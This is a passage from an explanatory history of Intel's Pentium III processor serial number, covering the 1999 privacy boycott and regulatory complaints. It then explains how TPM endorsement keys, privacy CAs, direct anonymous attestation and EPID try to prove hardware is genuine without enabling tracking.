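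Pentium III users never faced this pressure. In May 2000 a Microsoft spokesman told The Register that Microsoft had never used the number and added, "We don't know of any software company that has" (*So farewell then, Intel PSN*, 2000). This is only weak evidence against Weinberg, because most PCs in use in 1999 had older processors, and a website that required a serial number would have turned away most of its visitors. Requiring one would have become practical only after several more years of numbered chips, and Intel dropped the feature before then.

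### The identifiers that already existed

Some security experts saw little reason for concern. Markus Kuhn (1999), a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued this in *Re: Intel announcements at RSA '99*, a message he sent to a cryptography mailing list two days after Gelsinger's speech. Many PCs already held serial numbers in the BIOS and in various add-on devices, and a simple program could combine them into a unique identifier for the machine. Windows also had a serial number that applications could read. Kuhn added that processor numbers identify processors, not people, who use many computers and replace them every few years.

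Like the Pentium III, each Ethernet card has a unique number, which computers on the same local network use as its address. Michael Van Loon, a software developer who wrote to Tom's Hardware, noted that software could easily send this address across the internet and that owners had no switch to turn it off.

Sun Microsystems workstations had an identifier even closer to Intel's. Sun stored a serial number in a chip on the main circuit board, and the machine combined it with a code for the model to form a "host ID". The *Sun System Handbook* (2012) says that some companies used the host ID to license software to one machine. The *FLEXlm End User Manual*, for a licensing program that many software makers used, told customers to supply the host ID on a Sun and the Ethernet address on some other makes. The check was easy to evade. *SUMMARY: sun unique h/w identifier*, a collection of replies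 from Sun administrators, warned that people could change both identifiers in software.

Kuhn was right that Intel was not the first to number computers, and that a company determined to recognise a PC could often do so. The argument is weaker when it comes to linking different companies' records. Two companies that each combined the serial numbers of a PC's parts would get matching results only if they used the same parts and combined the numbers in the same way, and a new disk or sound card might change the result. Intel's number would let them match their records without coordinating.

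The other identifiers also had gaps. Home users with dial-up connections often had no Ethernet card, and their IP address usually changed each time they connected. RealNetworks' identifier was useful mainly to RealNetworks, and Sun's customers were largely universities and businesses. Intel, by contrast, made most of the processors in personal computers, and Weinberg reports that it also planned to put serial numbers in its chips for phones and television set-top boxes.

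The public had not accepted the older identifiers. Many people did not know they existed. In March 1999, users learned that Microsoft Word and Excel put in each document an identifier that included the address of the PC's Ethernet card, if it had one. The Windows 98 registration program had been sending the same address to Microsoft along with the customer's name and telephone number. Microsoft promised to stop both practices. RealNetworks changed its player because of bad publicity over another of its programs, RealJukebox, which was found to report which CDs people played, along with a number that the company could match to their email addresses. These identifiers gave people reason to worry about other companies as well as Intel.

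Kuhn's point about people and processors supports the security critics more than it supports Intel. A bank must know that the right person is at the keyboard, which it cannot learn from a processor number. A company that compiles profiles can still use the number, because it can tolerate mistakes about who is at the keyboard.

### Too weak for security, good enough for tracking

Intel's critics complained that anyone could fake the serial number and also that it would let companies track people across the internet. Both complaints were sound, though they seemed to conflict. The number could provide security only if would-be impostors reported it truthfully, but companies could use it to track anyone who didn't fake it.

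If 1,000 people visit a website that reads the serial number and ten of them send a false one, the site's owner has correct numbers for 99% of visitors. That is excellent for a marketing database, but useless for security if those ten are the fraudsters the owner meant to keep out.

Schneier predicted that within days of the chip's release hackers would offer patches that sent random numbers. If everyone had installed one, tracking by serial number would have stopped working. But ordinary owners rarely install such patches, while fraudsters would have had a strong reason to. Schneier compared the serial number to the Clipper chip, encryption hardware that the US government proposed in 1993, with officials holding spare keys. He wrote that criminals would get round the system and "those who don't know any better will find their privacy violated".

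The two faults also made each other worse. Each time an honest customer sent the true number, another company could add to its file on that customer, and its employees, or hackers who broke into its systems, could copy the number and use it elsewhere.

Kuhn said that real security would have required a key pair inside the processor, certified by the manufacturer and inaccessible to all software, including the operating system. Schmitz also thought that a secure design needed encryption circuits in the chip, but said that their size, export restrictions and the difficulty of managing the keys ruled them out. A secret key would have protected against forgery but not, by itself, against tracking.

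### A list of stolen processors

Schneier favoured a database of stolen processors that would have let manufacturers, dealers and customers check a chip much as car buyers check a vehicle identification number. He thought this would reduce the market for stolen processors to zero.

An FBI agent quoted in The Seattle Times' *High-Tech Theft On The Rise* (1995) counted 46 armed robberies of chip manufacturers, distributors and handlers in Silicon Valley in the first five months of that year. Schneier wrote that thieves were hijacking trucks loaded with Pentium IIs and sometimes killing the drivers. Stolen chips were also hard to trace. The Christian Science Monitor's *Silicon Is Hotter Than Bank Loot* reported that they often changed hands eight to 15 times before a manufacturer bought them.

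Intel had earlier announced, after a series of robberies, that it would stamp serial numbers on chips to prevent thefts from its distributors (Los Angeles Times, 1993). The forgers who relabelled slow Pentium IIs could presumably replace a stamped number too, but a number inside the silicon was harder to replace.

Schneier's objection to the serial number also doesn't apply to the database. A buyer who has the processor can put it in a trusted PC and read the number with trusted software, so the seller cannot lie about it. The database would do little harm to privacy because it needs to list only stolen chips. Intel or its distributors would need to know which numbers were in each shipment, but not who eventually bought each chip.

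"Zero" was still optimistic, because the scheme would work only if victims reported thefts promptly and buyers checked the serial numbers. A manufacturer offered a suspiciously low price might choose not to check. Dealers would also have to install each processor to read its number, which would be tedious for a crate of several hundred.

Intel declined anyway. It also told Tom's Hardware that the number was not meant to combat re-marked processors, and that it had no plans for a list matching numbers to rated speeds. It may have feared that any central list would undermine its promise not to track customers. Intel therefore promoted the number for remote checks, where people could fake it, and rejected the uses where a buyer could inspect the chip.

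Processors are again valuable enough to attract organised thieves. Fortune (2026) reports that thieves took more than $7 million worth of Nvidia chips from a California warehouse in December 2024, within a day of their scheduled delivery to the server maker Supermicro.

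## The 1999 boycott and Intel's withdrawal of the feature

Intel had reason to expect objections before it announced the serial number on 20 January 1999. According to The Register, there had been "vigorous internal lobbying" over the plan to launch the Pentium III with the number switched on. Intel had also spent several weeks in talks with Junkbusters, a New Jersey company that lobbied on technology issues, according to an Intel spokesman in the CNN story *Privacy groups to announce boycott of Intel products* (forwarded to a mailing list by Brian High, 1999). Intel still went ahead with the number on by default.

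### The first nine days

Criticism from Congress came within two days. On Friday 22 January, Edward Markey of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on a House subcommittee for consumer protection, urged Intel to reconsider and "to better balance both commercial and privacy objectives".

On Monday 25 January, Junkbusters called for a boycott of all Intel products until the company disabled the number. The campaign groups Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), in Washington, and Privacy International, in London, joined the call. They unveiled a parody of the "Intel Inside" logo, with the same swirl around the words "Big Brother Inside", and gave their website the same name. The logo was a good target because Intel had spent years teaching buyers to look for it. Its advertising cost $1.3 billion in 1998 (Cox, 1999, *Intel Demands Privacy Standards on Ad Sites*).

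The boycott looked unlikely to put much economic pressure on Intel, which made about 85% of the world's computer processors and would not start selling the Pentium III for another month. The Christian Science Monitor's *New computer chip* called it the first broad boycott of a product over privacy, so the organisers had no earlier case to learn from.

Intel changed its plans four hours after the groups announced the boycott, according to an Associated Press report that somebody using the name Xena - Warrior Princess (1999) posted to the Cypherpunks mailing list under the title *P3*. Intel promised free software that would keep the number off unless the owner turned it on. "We made the decision to change this morning," a spokesman told Computerworld New Zealand. He said the number should not be on automatically for people who weren't "technologically savvy".

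The boycott probably prompted the decision, or at least hastened it. Intel had met EPIC and Junkbusters the week before, so it already knew their objections, and it could have waited for its next meeting with them, planned for that Thursday. The concession was also easy to make, because Intel had always intended to supply a program for turning the number off and only had to change the program's default setting.

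Even after the change, every Pentium III started up with its number readable, and software had to hide it each time. News reports made the change sound larger than it was. Computerworld New Zealand wrote that Intel would ship the processors themselves with the number off, and the Associated Press said much the same about chips Intel had not yet made.

The campaigners welcomed the change as "one small step" but continued the boycott. David Banisar of EPIC pointed out that websites could still refuse to admit anyone who kept the number hidden. Jason Catlett, the president of Junkbusters, called the chips Intel had already made "toxic hardware" and said the company should destroy them.

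Catlett also thought Intel had embarrassed the US government, and said Intel's announcement was "throwing kerosene on the fire". David Aaron, an undersecretary of commerce, was due that same Monday to begin talks in Europe, where he had to convince officials that American companies protected personal data adequately.

The meeting on Thursday 28 January lasted two hours and ended without a resolution. According to EPIC's *Previous Top News 1999* (1999), the organisers told Intel that the software was not enough. They wanted Intel to disable the number during production and recall the chips it had already shipped. They also extended the boycott to any PC maker that sold a Pentium III machine with the number included.

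On the same day, four organisations outside the boycott wrote to Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett. They were the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for Democracy and Technology, Consumer Action and Private Citizen. Their letter, which the ACLU published, was much more polite than Catlett had been. They supported Intel's aim of making online commerce safer and offered to explore other ways of doing it. But they also rejected the new default as a solution. They wrote that the number could turn the web into a place where people had to identify themselves, "whether the default is on or off".

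The Register later said that the number had never threatened privacy and that Intel had merely handled it badly, above all by having it switched on at launch. A better launch would surely have spared Intel some bad headlines, but it would not have satisfied the ACLU and its allies, who objected to what websites would demand once the number existed.

### How the PC makers chose the default

The argument over the default resumed on 17 February, when Intel previewed the Pentium III. The company said that many consumer PC makers were shipping machines with its control utility set to "off", and that the utility was not an issue for corporate customers. Catlett accused Intel of "sleight of hand". According to CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999), he argued that Intel had promised something it could not deliver, because PC makers had always controlled whether the number would be on.

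An Intel spokesman replied that every buyer would get the utility, either on the hard disk or, if the PC maker had not installed it in time, on a CD. Each side was partly right, because Intel decided how its utility behaved but could not make anyone install it. Despite what Intel had said about defaults, the serial number was on if the owner did not install the utility from the CD, as NEC acknowledged in one of its manuals.

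PC makers had a stronger means of control in the BIOS, where Intel could recommend but not require that they leave the number on. The World Socialist Web Site's *Privacy rights threatened by Intel's new computer chip* (1999) reported that Intel told PC makers in the last week of February that they could ship machines with the number off.

On 26 February 1999, the day Intel launched the Pentium III, ZDNet reported that the largest PC makers, IBM, Dell, Gateway and Compaq, would all ship PCs with the serial number turned off. Weinberg, who cites the report, says that the large makers turned it off in the BIOS on consumer machines.

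Turning the serial number off in the BIOS had a much greater effect than turning it off in Intel's utility. Once the BIOS had hidden the number, neither the utility nor an ordinary website or application could restore it. The BIOS setting also closed the gap during start-up that Gladman had found.

IBM's manual for the PC 300PL, an office desktop, explains how owners then had to turn the feature on. The owner started the setup program, opened the Advanced Setup and Processor Control menus, changed "Processor Serial Number Access" from disabled to enabled, saved the settings, and restarted the machine with the power switch. A shop that wanted the number for its security checks would have had to guide each customer through these steps.

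Weinberg had predicted that inertia would favour the number, because people who turned it on once would leave it on. But the big makers shipped their PCs with it off, and most owners would never open the setup program to change that, so their numbers would stay hidden.

The makers' motives are easy to guess. The serial number did little to help them sell home PCs, and it had made them targets of a boycott since 28 January. Customers could also buy PCs with the K6-III, a processor from Intel's rival AMD that had no serial number, as the campaigners recommended. Compaq and IBM already used AMD chips in some of their machines, according to The Register's *Intel sidesteps FTC probe* (1999).

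AMD, to which boycotters might have turned, did not rule out a serial number of its own. Its spokeswoman Gail Webb told the World Socialist Web Site that AMD understood the case for better security in online shopping, was concerned about privacy, and was "evaluating the alternatives".

The PC makers went further than Intel wanted, but not as far as the campaigners had asked. The number was still in the chip, and a later BIOS or a determined intruder might expose it. By May 2000 Intel had accepted the makers' approach and agreed to work with them to switch the number off before sale.

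### Arizona and the Federal Trade Commission

Some of Intel's critics turned to lawmakers and regulators. On 27 January Steve May, a Republican member of the Arizona House of Representatives, announced a bill to ban the manufacture and sale in the state of processors with serial numbers. The bill would also have stopped Arizona's government agencies from buying them, according to The Newtown Bee, a Connecticut newspaper.

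Intel had a large factory in Chandler, near Phoenix, which made a bill in Arizona especially awkward for the company. GayToday's *Intel Chip Ban to be Introduced in Arizona* reported that the announcement led Intel to seek a meeting. Legislators also had good reason to hesitate, since a ban on manufacture might have cost the state jobs. The bill does not appear to have become law.

GayToday covered the story because May was openly gay and because its readers had particular reason to fear a record of the websites they visited. An earlier article on the site had warned that the chip could "out" gay people. The head of Log Cabin Republicans, a group for gay members of the party, praised May and said that neither big government nor big corporations should trample individual rights. Opposition to the number therefore extended beyond the usual privacy campaigners to some Republicans, whose party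 was generally friendlier to business.

May argued that changing the default was not enough, because Microsoft and other Intel partners planned to build the serial number into their software. By its own account, Microsoft did not carry out any such plans.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices, was a more serious threat. EPIC had planned to meet FTC officials in the last week of January, and by mid-February it was drafting a request for a recall. On 22 February, eight consumer and privacy groups wrote to FTC chairman Robert Pitofsky asking for an inquiry.

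Four days later, on the day of the launch, the Center for Democracy and Technology and three other groups filed a formal complaint with the FTC. They asked it to stop Intel from shipping the chips, make PC makers that already had them disable the number securely before sale, and investigate the privacy issues. According to Tech Monitor's summary, they argued that Intel had deceived customers by presenting the number as a security feature without mentioning what it meant for privacy. The FTC indicated it would seriously consider the complaint.

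The complaint had weaknesses. Newspapers had by then been discussing the privacy risk for five weeks, so few buyers who followed the news could say that Intel had hidden it from them. To act against a practice as unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. Nobody had yet used the number to build a file on anyone, and the largest PC makers had just decided to ship it switched off, a decision that probably made it harder to persuade the FTC to intervene.

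Ari Schwartz of the Center for Democracy and Technology hoped that the FTC might address the serial number in an existing case, due to go to trial on 9 March, in which it accused Intel of abusing its monopoly. The case ended without helping the privacy groups. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Intel Corporation, a corporation*, the dispute was over technical information that Intel had denied to three computer companies, and a consent order of 3 August 1999 limited Intel's power to withhold such information.

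There is no sign that the FTC ever ruled on the privacy complaint. EPIC followed the agency closely and would have had good reason to publicise a decision, but its 1999 news includes none. EPIC did cover the FTC's report to Congress that summer, under the headline "FTC Tells Consumers 'You're on your own.'" The FTC had found that few commercial websites followed basic privacy practices, but it still recommended no new law.

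The FTC may not have kept track of such complaints. In June 1999 EPIC requested all of the agency's records on privacy complaints under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government documents. EPIC sued over the records that autumn. According to its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief*, FTC staff had replied by telephone that the agency had no system for tracking privacy complaints and could not say when it would answer the request.

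Some people also suspected that the government had helped create the serial number. Weinberg mentions a call, in a working paper for the European Parliament, for the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI to explain their role in it. EPIC was well placed to look for evidence. In 1999 it released documents on the Secret Service's part in a private database of driving-licence photographs and sued the NSA for papers about the legality of its surveillance, but it announced no documents about Intel that year. The suspicion was understandable so soon after the government had openly sponsored the Clipper chip, but it remained unproven.

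### Whether the boycott hurt sales

No published figures show that the boycott reduced sales of the Pentium III. An Intel spokesman had said beforehand that its effect would be "difficult to tell".

The Register reported on 9 March that AMD had for the first time supplied more chips than Intel for PCs sold for under $1,000 in American shops. This is weak evidence for the campaigners, because a market research company had announced it in February, before anyone could buy a Pentium III, and it concerned cheap PCs, while the Pentium III was Intel's fastest desktop processor.

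Later sales are also hard to interpret. The FTC (2009) said in a complaint against Intel that the company lost its technological edge in parts of the market after AMD released its Athlon processor in 1999. Customers who chose an Athlon that autumn may have wanted privacy, but more likely wanted a faster PC. But Intel also planned to spend more than $300 million advertising the Pentium III, which would have hidden a modest loss of customers. There was no version of the chip without a serial number to compare it with. And once the big PC makers had switched the number off, customers worried about privacy had less reason to avoid their machines.

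Intel's shares rose slightly, to just over $129, on the day the boycott began, according to CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999). On 18 February, as Catlett accused the company of deception, they were up more than $4 at $128.75. Share prices move for many reasons, but these gains don't suggest that traders expected a costly revolt by customers.

The damage to Intel's reputation was easier to see. IT World Canada reported that the story had reached the top of The New York Times's front page, and Computerworld New Zealand called the number a big headache for Intel on the eve of the launch. Intel gave privacy more attention afterwards. In August 1999 it announced that websites carrying its advertisements would have to tell visitors what personal details they collected. The serial number was at most one of the reasons for this, since Cox reported it as a move to discourage government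 regulation, and IBM, Microsoft and Disney had already done something similar.

### Why Willamette had no serial number

In early 1999 Intel planned to put a serial number in all its future processors. By spring 2000 it had changed its mind about Willamette, the design it later sold as the Pentium 4. On 28 April 2000, the day after Wired broke the story, *Intel disables ID tracking in chips* (McCoy, 2000) reported that Intel would leave the number out of Willamette and later processors, "ending a year-long battle with privacy advocates". Intel confirmed the decision about Willamette on 4 May but gave a different reason.

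Intel's British spokesman told The Register that better technologies for security and asset management were emerging, such as those of the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), the industry group that Intel and four other companies had founded the previous October. Intel answered "No" when asked whether pressure from privacy groups had led it to drop the serial number, but the spokesman conceded "an element of negativity surrounding processor serial numbers" when The Register pressed him.

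The anonymous Intel source in Wired had been more candid, saying that the number's benefits to Intel did not justify the bad reputation it brought. Another spokesman gave The Register a third reason: "PSN just wasn't picked up by the security guys." He added that some corporate IT managers might use it.

Intel's official explanation is the weakest of these. The alliance was working on the kind of design that Intel's technical critics had called for, so Intel may well have seen it as the future. But in May 2000 the alliance had not yet published a specification, so PC makers had nothing to install. A senior person at Intel told The Register that digital certificates, digital signatures, smart cards, network card addresses and biometrics could replace the number in the meantime. The reporter remarked that all of these had been available before Intel introduced the number.

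Intel announced the end of the serial number before the alliance had published any design to replace it, which suggests that it expected few customers to notice. If important customers had relied on the number, Intel would presumably have kept it until the replacement was ready. Microsoft's statement that it knew of no software company using the number supports this inference. So does the spokesman's remark about "the security guys", though a company embarrassed by a boycott might prefer to say that a product had failed to sell.

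The protests helped keep demand for the serial number low. After the big PC makers shipped their machines with the number turned off, a software company that required it would have had to ask customers to turn it on in the BIOS menus. Few companies would accept the support calls and bad publicity for a check that a competent thief could fake. The lack of users then made it easy for Intel to drop the feature. It is impossible to say how much the campaign contributed, because the number was a poor security tool from the start and might have failed without any protest.

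The order of Intel's concessions suggests that cost mattered a great deal. Intel changed the setting of a free program within hours. After about a month, it let PC makers choose their own BIOS default, which cost it little more. It never agreed to recall the Pentium III or disable the number at the factory, and it kept selling the chip with the number inside even after giving up on the feature. The number disappeared only when Intel released a new design, which it would have done anyway.

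Intel may not have had to redesign Willamette to remove the serial number. The Register had found a paper promoting the number on Intel's website only ten days before the announcement, and concluded that the decision was recent. It guessed that the circuit was already part of Willamette and that Intel would fill it with zeros.

The Wired source's explanation fits these facts best because it includes both the bad reputation and the small gains. The protests made the serial number a nuisance to Intel, and demand for it was so low that Intel lost little by dropping it. The same protests might not have succeeded if banks, film studios or Microsoft had come to depend on the number.

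Intel kept the larger plan that Gelsinger had presented in January 1999. Weinberg noticed that by the spring of 2000 the company had stopped mentioning the serial number publicly and was drawing attention to the TCPA instead. The alliance also wanted to let remote parties check a PC's identity before trusting it, but it now emphasised that owners must control both their personal information and the system's ability to identify itself.

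## The TPM endorsement key and the attempts to keep it private

The industry alliance that Intel pointed to in 2000 put the identity in a separate component, the TPM. On a PC of that period, this was a small, slow chip on the main circuit board. The Linux developer Matthew Garrett wrote in *A short introduction to TPMs* (2013) that his laptop's TPM took 1.5 seconds to load a key and decrypt five bytes. A TPM doesn't need to be fast, because its job is to hold keys that the rest of the PC cannot copy.

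### A key that never leaves the chip

Every TPM has an endorsement key (EK), a key pair unique to that chip. The private half never leaves the TPM. The manufacturer can issue a certificate for the public half to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. The certificate may be stored on the TPM or on a server run by the manufacturer, according to *Peacock* (2026), a paper on monitoring PC firmware.

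Schneier had objected that a website cannot verify the serial number a Pentium III's software sends. With an EK, the website can test the PC by encrypting a random secret with the public half of the EK and checking whether the PC can send the secret back.

The small RSA key from the first section shows how this works. The private key was 7, and the public key was the pair 3 and 33. To send the secret 4, the website raises 4 to the third power, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The TPM raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. A patched operating system cannot fake this answer because it doesn't have the private key. Kuhn had called for this kind of key pair in 1999.

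The test shows that a genuine TPM answered, but not that the TPM is in the machine the visitor is using. A reader asked Garrett what would stop someone from having a dubious PC forward the questions it receives to a clean one. "Nothing," Garrett replied, since this would be like having a TPM connected over the internet.

The EK solves the problem of forgery, but it makes tracking easier if the owner shows it to everyone, because every website then receives the same public key and can verify that it is genuine. In TPM 1.2, the version most PCs had before 2014, nobody could erase the EK once the manufacturer had installed it, according to *Privacy Concerns of TPM 2.0* (Loutfi and Jøsang, 2016).

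In *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007), Jan Camenisch, a cryptographer at IBM, explained why giving every TPM the same secret key would fail. The shared key would prevent websites from telling TPMs apart, but once someone extracted it from one chip and published it, websites could no longer distinguish real TPMs from fake ones. The designers needed TPMs that looked alike to websites and a way to shut out a single chip whose secret had leaked.

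### The privacy CA

Their first solution was a privacy CA, a third party that sees the EK so that websites don't have to. It certifies a substitute, which current specifications call an attestation key and older ones an attestation identity key. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The TPM generates a new key pair, the attestation key, and keeps the private half.
2. The PC sends the privacy CA the public half, along with the certificate for its EK.
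3. The CA checks the manufacturer's signature on the EK certificate and makes sure that the EK is not on a list of compromised keys. It may also refuse an EK that has made suspiciously many requests.
4. The CA prepares a certificate saying that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM. The certificate does not mention the EK.
5. The CA encrypts this certificate with a one-time key. It then locks the one-time key so that opening it takes both the private half of the EK and a fingerprint of the attestation key.
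6. The TPM opens the package, using the fingerprint of the attestation key it actually holds, and gives the one-time key to the PC, which decrypts the certificate.
7. When a website sends a fresh challenge, the TPM signs it with the attestation key, together with the hashes of the PC's software. The PC sends the website this signature and the certificate.

Steps 5 and 6 prevent two kinds of fraud. EK certificates are not secret, so a cheat could copy someone else's and submit it with a key of his own, but only the victim's TPM could open the package he got back. A cheat with a genuine TPM could also try to get a certificate for a key that he keeps in ordinary software, where he could copy it to many PCs. His TPM would have the right EK but not a key with the right fingerprint, so it could not recover the one-time key.

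The website receives an attestation key, the CA's certificate and a valid signature, but no information about the EK. A TPM can have any number of attestation keys, so its owner can use a different one for each website. If the owner does this, two websites that compare their records will find no key in common.

But the CA has seen which EK goes with each of those attestation keys. If it cooperates with a website, or if its records leak, the website can identify the TPM it dealt with, as Camenisch pointed out. Garrett imagined someone breaking into a privacy CA and finding that the same TPM had been used to visit a site for religious videos and a pornographic one. The intruder could also certify fake TPMs, so every website would have to trust the CA's security too.

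The CA could delete its records, but they are useful when a TPM is compromised. If somebody extracts the private half of an EK, the CA can refuse further requests under that EK, but it can cancel the certificates it has already issued only if it knows which ones they are. Camenisch also raised the practical difficulty that certificate authorities normally keep their most sensitive systems offline, while a privacy CA has to be available whenever a user wants a new attestation key.

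Hardly anyone ran a privacy CA. Garrett knew of no public, trusted one in 2013 and suspected that fear of liability was the reason. A CA would also have had trouble serving most PCs, because it needs an EK certificate and many TPMs had none. Garrett knew of only two manufacturers, Infineon and STMicro, that supplied them, and only with recent parts. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), which writes the TPM specifications, acknowledged in its *Infrastructure CMC Profile for EK/Platform Certificate Enrollment for TPMv1.2 Specification* that manufacturers often did not issue the certificates people assumed they would.

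More demand might not have helped privacy much. FIDIS, a European research network on digital identity, expected few such third parties to survive in the market. Its *Study on the Impact of Trusted Computing on Identity and Identity Management* warned that detailed profiles of people would then collect in a few places. A company can run a CA for its own laptops without this worry, since it already knows which employee has which machine. But customers who wanted to stay anonymous needed an outside CA, and there was little money in providing one.

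### Direct anonymous attestation

Mike Fratto reported in Network Computing (2005) that the European Union had also raised concerns about the EK and the trusted third party. The TCG responded by adding direct anonymous attestation (DAA) to TPM 1.2. Ernie Brickell of Intel, Jan Camenisch of IBM and Liqun Chen of Hewlett-Packard designed the protocol and published it in 2004. DAA still uses a third party, the issuer, but the issuer cannot recognise the TPM afterwards, even with a website's help.

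The description here follows Camenisch's account, with one simplification: the real protocol splits the TPM's secret into two parts.

A TPM enrols with an issuer once. The issuer has published four large numbers, n, R, S and Z. The first of these, n, is the product of two primes that only the issuer knows. The TPM chooses a random secret f and a second random number a, and calculates

U = R^f × S^a mod n

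where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The TPM sends U to the issuer and uses its EK to prove that U came from a genuine TPM. The issuer can't work out f from U, because almost any other f would give the same U with a different a.

The issuer then chooses a prime number e and a random number b, and calculates

A = (Z ÷ (U × S^b))^(1/e) mod n

Taking this root is easy for someone who knows the two primes and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible for everyone else. A therefore serves as the issuer's signature on f, although the issuer has never seen f. The issuer sends back A, e and b. If v is the sum of a and b, the TPM and its PC now hold numbers that satisfy

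A^e × R^f × S^v = Z mod n

Anyone who has A, e, f and v can check this equation with the issuer's public numbers. But if the PC sent all four to a website, the website could impersonate the TPM. The PC and TPM instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show the website that they have numbers that satisfy the equation, without revealing anything else about those numbers.

The simplest proof of this kind is Schnorr's protocol, which Camenisch uses as a building block. Suppose everyone knows that 2^f leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, and a prover wants to show that she knows f, which is 7.

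1. The prover picks a random number, 5, and calculates 2^5, which is 32. She sends the remainder after division by 23, which is 9.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, 3.
3. The prover calculates 5 − 3 × 7, which is −16. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps when one divides by 23, so she can add 22 and send 6.
4. The verifier calculates 2^6 × 13^3, which is 140,608. The remainder after division by 23 is 9, as it should be.

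Someone who didn't know f could prepare a false first message that worked for one particular challenge, but would then have to hope that the verifier chose that challenge. Such a guess often succeeds with numbers this small, but practically never with the large numbers used in practice. The verifier learns nothing about f from the exchange, because he could have invented all of it himself by choosing the 3 and the 6 first and then working out the 9.

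DAA applies the same idea to all the secret numbers in the longer equation. The PC gets the challenge from a hash that includes the website's nonce, which turns the conversation into a signature. The PC also has to disguise A, since a website would recognise the same A on the next visit. Before each proof, it multiplies A by a random power of S and adjusts v so that the equation still holds. One enrolment is therefore enough for any number of anonymous proofs in Camenisch's protocol, although Fratto told readers that full anonymity required a new enrolment each time.

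#### The pseudonym

So far, a thief who extracted f and the signature from one TPM could make as many fake TPMs as he liked, and nobody could detect them. DAA therefore requires each proof to include a pseudonym,

N = ζ^f

where ζ (the Greek letter zeta) is a number called the base. This calculation also keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed large prime. The TPM sends ζ and N, and proves that the f in the pseudonym is the same f that the issuer signed.

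Whether a website can recognise a returning TPM depends on how the PC chooses the base ζ. If the website lets the PC pick a new random ζ for each visit, the pseudonym N is different every time, and a website that doesn't know the TPM's secret f cannot tell whether two pseudonyms came from the same TPM. If the website instead requires the PC to derive ζ by hashing the website's name, the TPM has the same N on every visit to that website and a different N elsewhere.

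If f is 7 and the prime is 23, as before, a website whose name gives the base 2 sees the pseudonym 13, because 2^7 is 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. A website whose name gives the base 3 sees 2, because 3^7 is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 2. With numbers this small, the websites could try every f until one fitted both pseudonyms. Camenisch suggests values of f that are 208 bits long, so there are far too many to try.

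A website can also change the name it uses, perhaps every day, so that it can spot a TPM that appears 500 times in an afternoon but can't follow it for a month. If every website used the same base ζ, N would identify the TPM everywhere, as a serial number does. Two companies that agreed on a name would also get matching pseudonyms, so the user's software needs to reject a name that doesn't belong to the website using it.

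#### Blocking a leaked secret

Suppose someone extracts the secret 7 from a TPM and publishes it. A website then receives a proof with the random base 8 and the pseudonym 12. It calculates 8^7, which is 2,097,152, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 12. This matches the pseudonym, so the proof used the leaked secret and the website rejects it. The website can run this check against every secret on a list of leaked ones, even though the base is random.

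No authority needs to approve the list. If someone publishes f together with A, e and v, anyone can confirm that they fit the issuer's equation, so a troublemaker cannot block innocent TPMs by making up numbers. But publishing f also reduces the privacy of the TPM's owner, because anyone who kept the TPM's earlier proofs can check them against f and find out which visits were hers.

The check also works only if f becomes known. A thief who sells fake proofs but never publishes f can continue indefinitely at websites that accept random bases. He might attract attention at websites that insist on their own base, because all his customers would share one pseudonym there.

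#### Flaws in practice

A TPM is too weak to do all these calculations quickly, so DAA leaves most of them to the PC. The PC cannot produce a valid proof without the TPM, but malicious software on the PC can still break the user's anonymity by adding an identifier to every message the TPM sends. Camenisch considered this unavoidable, since the PC controls all of the TPM's communication, but noted that anonymity returns once the user removes the software.

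Other weaknesses were in the protocol itself. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, showed that corrupt administrators could violate users' privacy because the protocol left too much to the PC. Chen was one of DAA's designers. In *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, the three later used automated software to find a flaw in the protocol that even an attacker who only listened could exploit. They repaired the protocol and proved the new version secure within their mathematical model.

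### Two websites and one PC

The earlier example of Ruth Adler shows how the designs differ. A software shop knows her name and address, while an epilepsy forum knows her only as "heron22". Suppose that both websites ask her PC to identify itself and that, when there is a privacy CA, she uses a separate attestation key for each.

| Design | What each website learns alone | What they learn by comparing records | What they learn if the CA or issuer helps |
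|---|---|---|---|
| Bare serial number | The PC has visited before, unless it sends a false number | heron22 uses Ruth's PC, if the number is true | No help needed |
| EK shown to everyone | The same genuine TPM has visited before | heron22 uses Ruth's PC | No help needed |
| Privacy CA | The same attestation key has visited before | Nothing new | heron22 uses Ruth's PC |
| DAA, base from the website's name | The same pseudonym has visited before: 13 at the shop, 2 at the forum | Nothing new | Nothing new |
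| DAA, random base | The visitor has a genuine TPM | Nothing new | Nothing new |

The shop can still protect Ruth's account with any design except the last. If she asks it to accept orders only from her PC, it can remember her attestation key or the pseudonym 13, and a thief using another PC will fail the check. That pseudonym is useless to the forum. Random bases suit a website that needs to keep out fake devices but doesn't need to recognize returning visitors.

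The table covers only what the chip reveals to the websites. They may still be able to match Ruth's records if she gives both the same email address, or visits both from the same internet connection within a minute. DAA stops the hardware from adding to such clues but does not remove them.

### Enhanced Privacy ID

Intel later built a scheme related to DAA, known as EPID, into its own chips. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007) addresses the problem of a thief who steals a chip's secret but never publishes it. Under EPID, a website can report a signature and have the chip that made it shut out, even though nobody knows the chip's secret or which chip it is.

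It does this with a list of pseudonyms from suspicious signatures. Every chip must prove that its secret could not have produced any of them. Suppose the list contains the base 8 and the pseudonym 12. A chip whose secret is 4 calculates 8^4 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. Since this isn't 12, the chip can prove, without revealing the 4, that the pseudonym isn't its own. A chip whose secret is 7 gets 12 and cannot produce the proof. The method slows as the list grows because each entry needs a separate proof.

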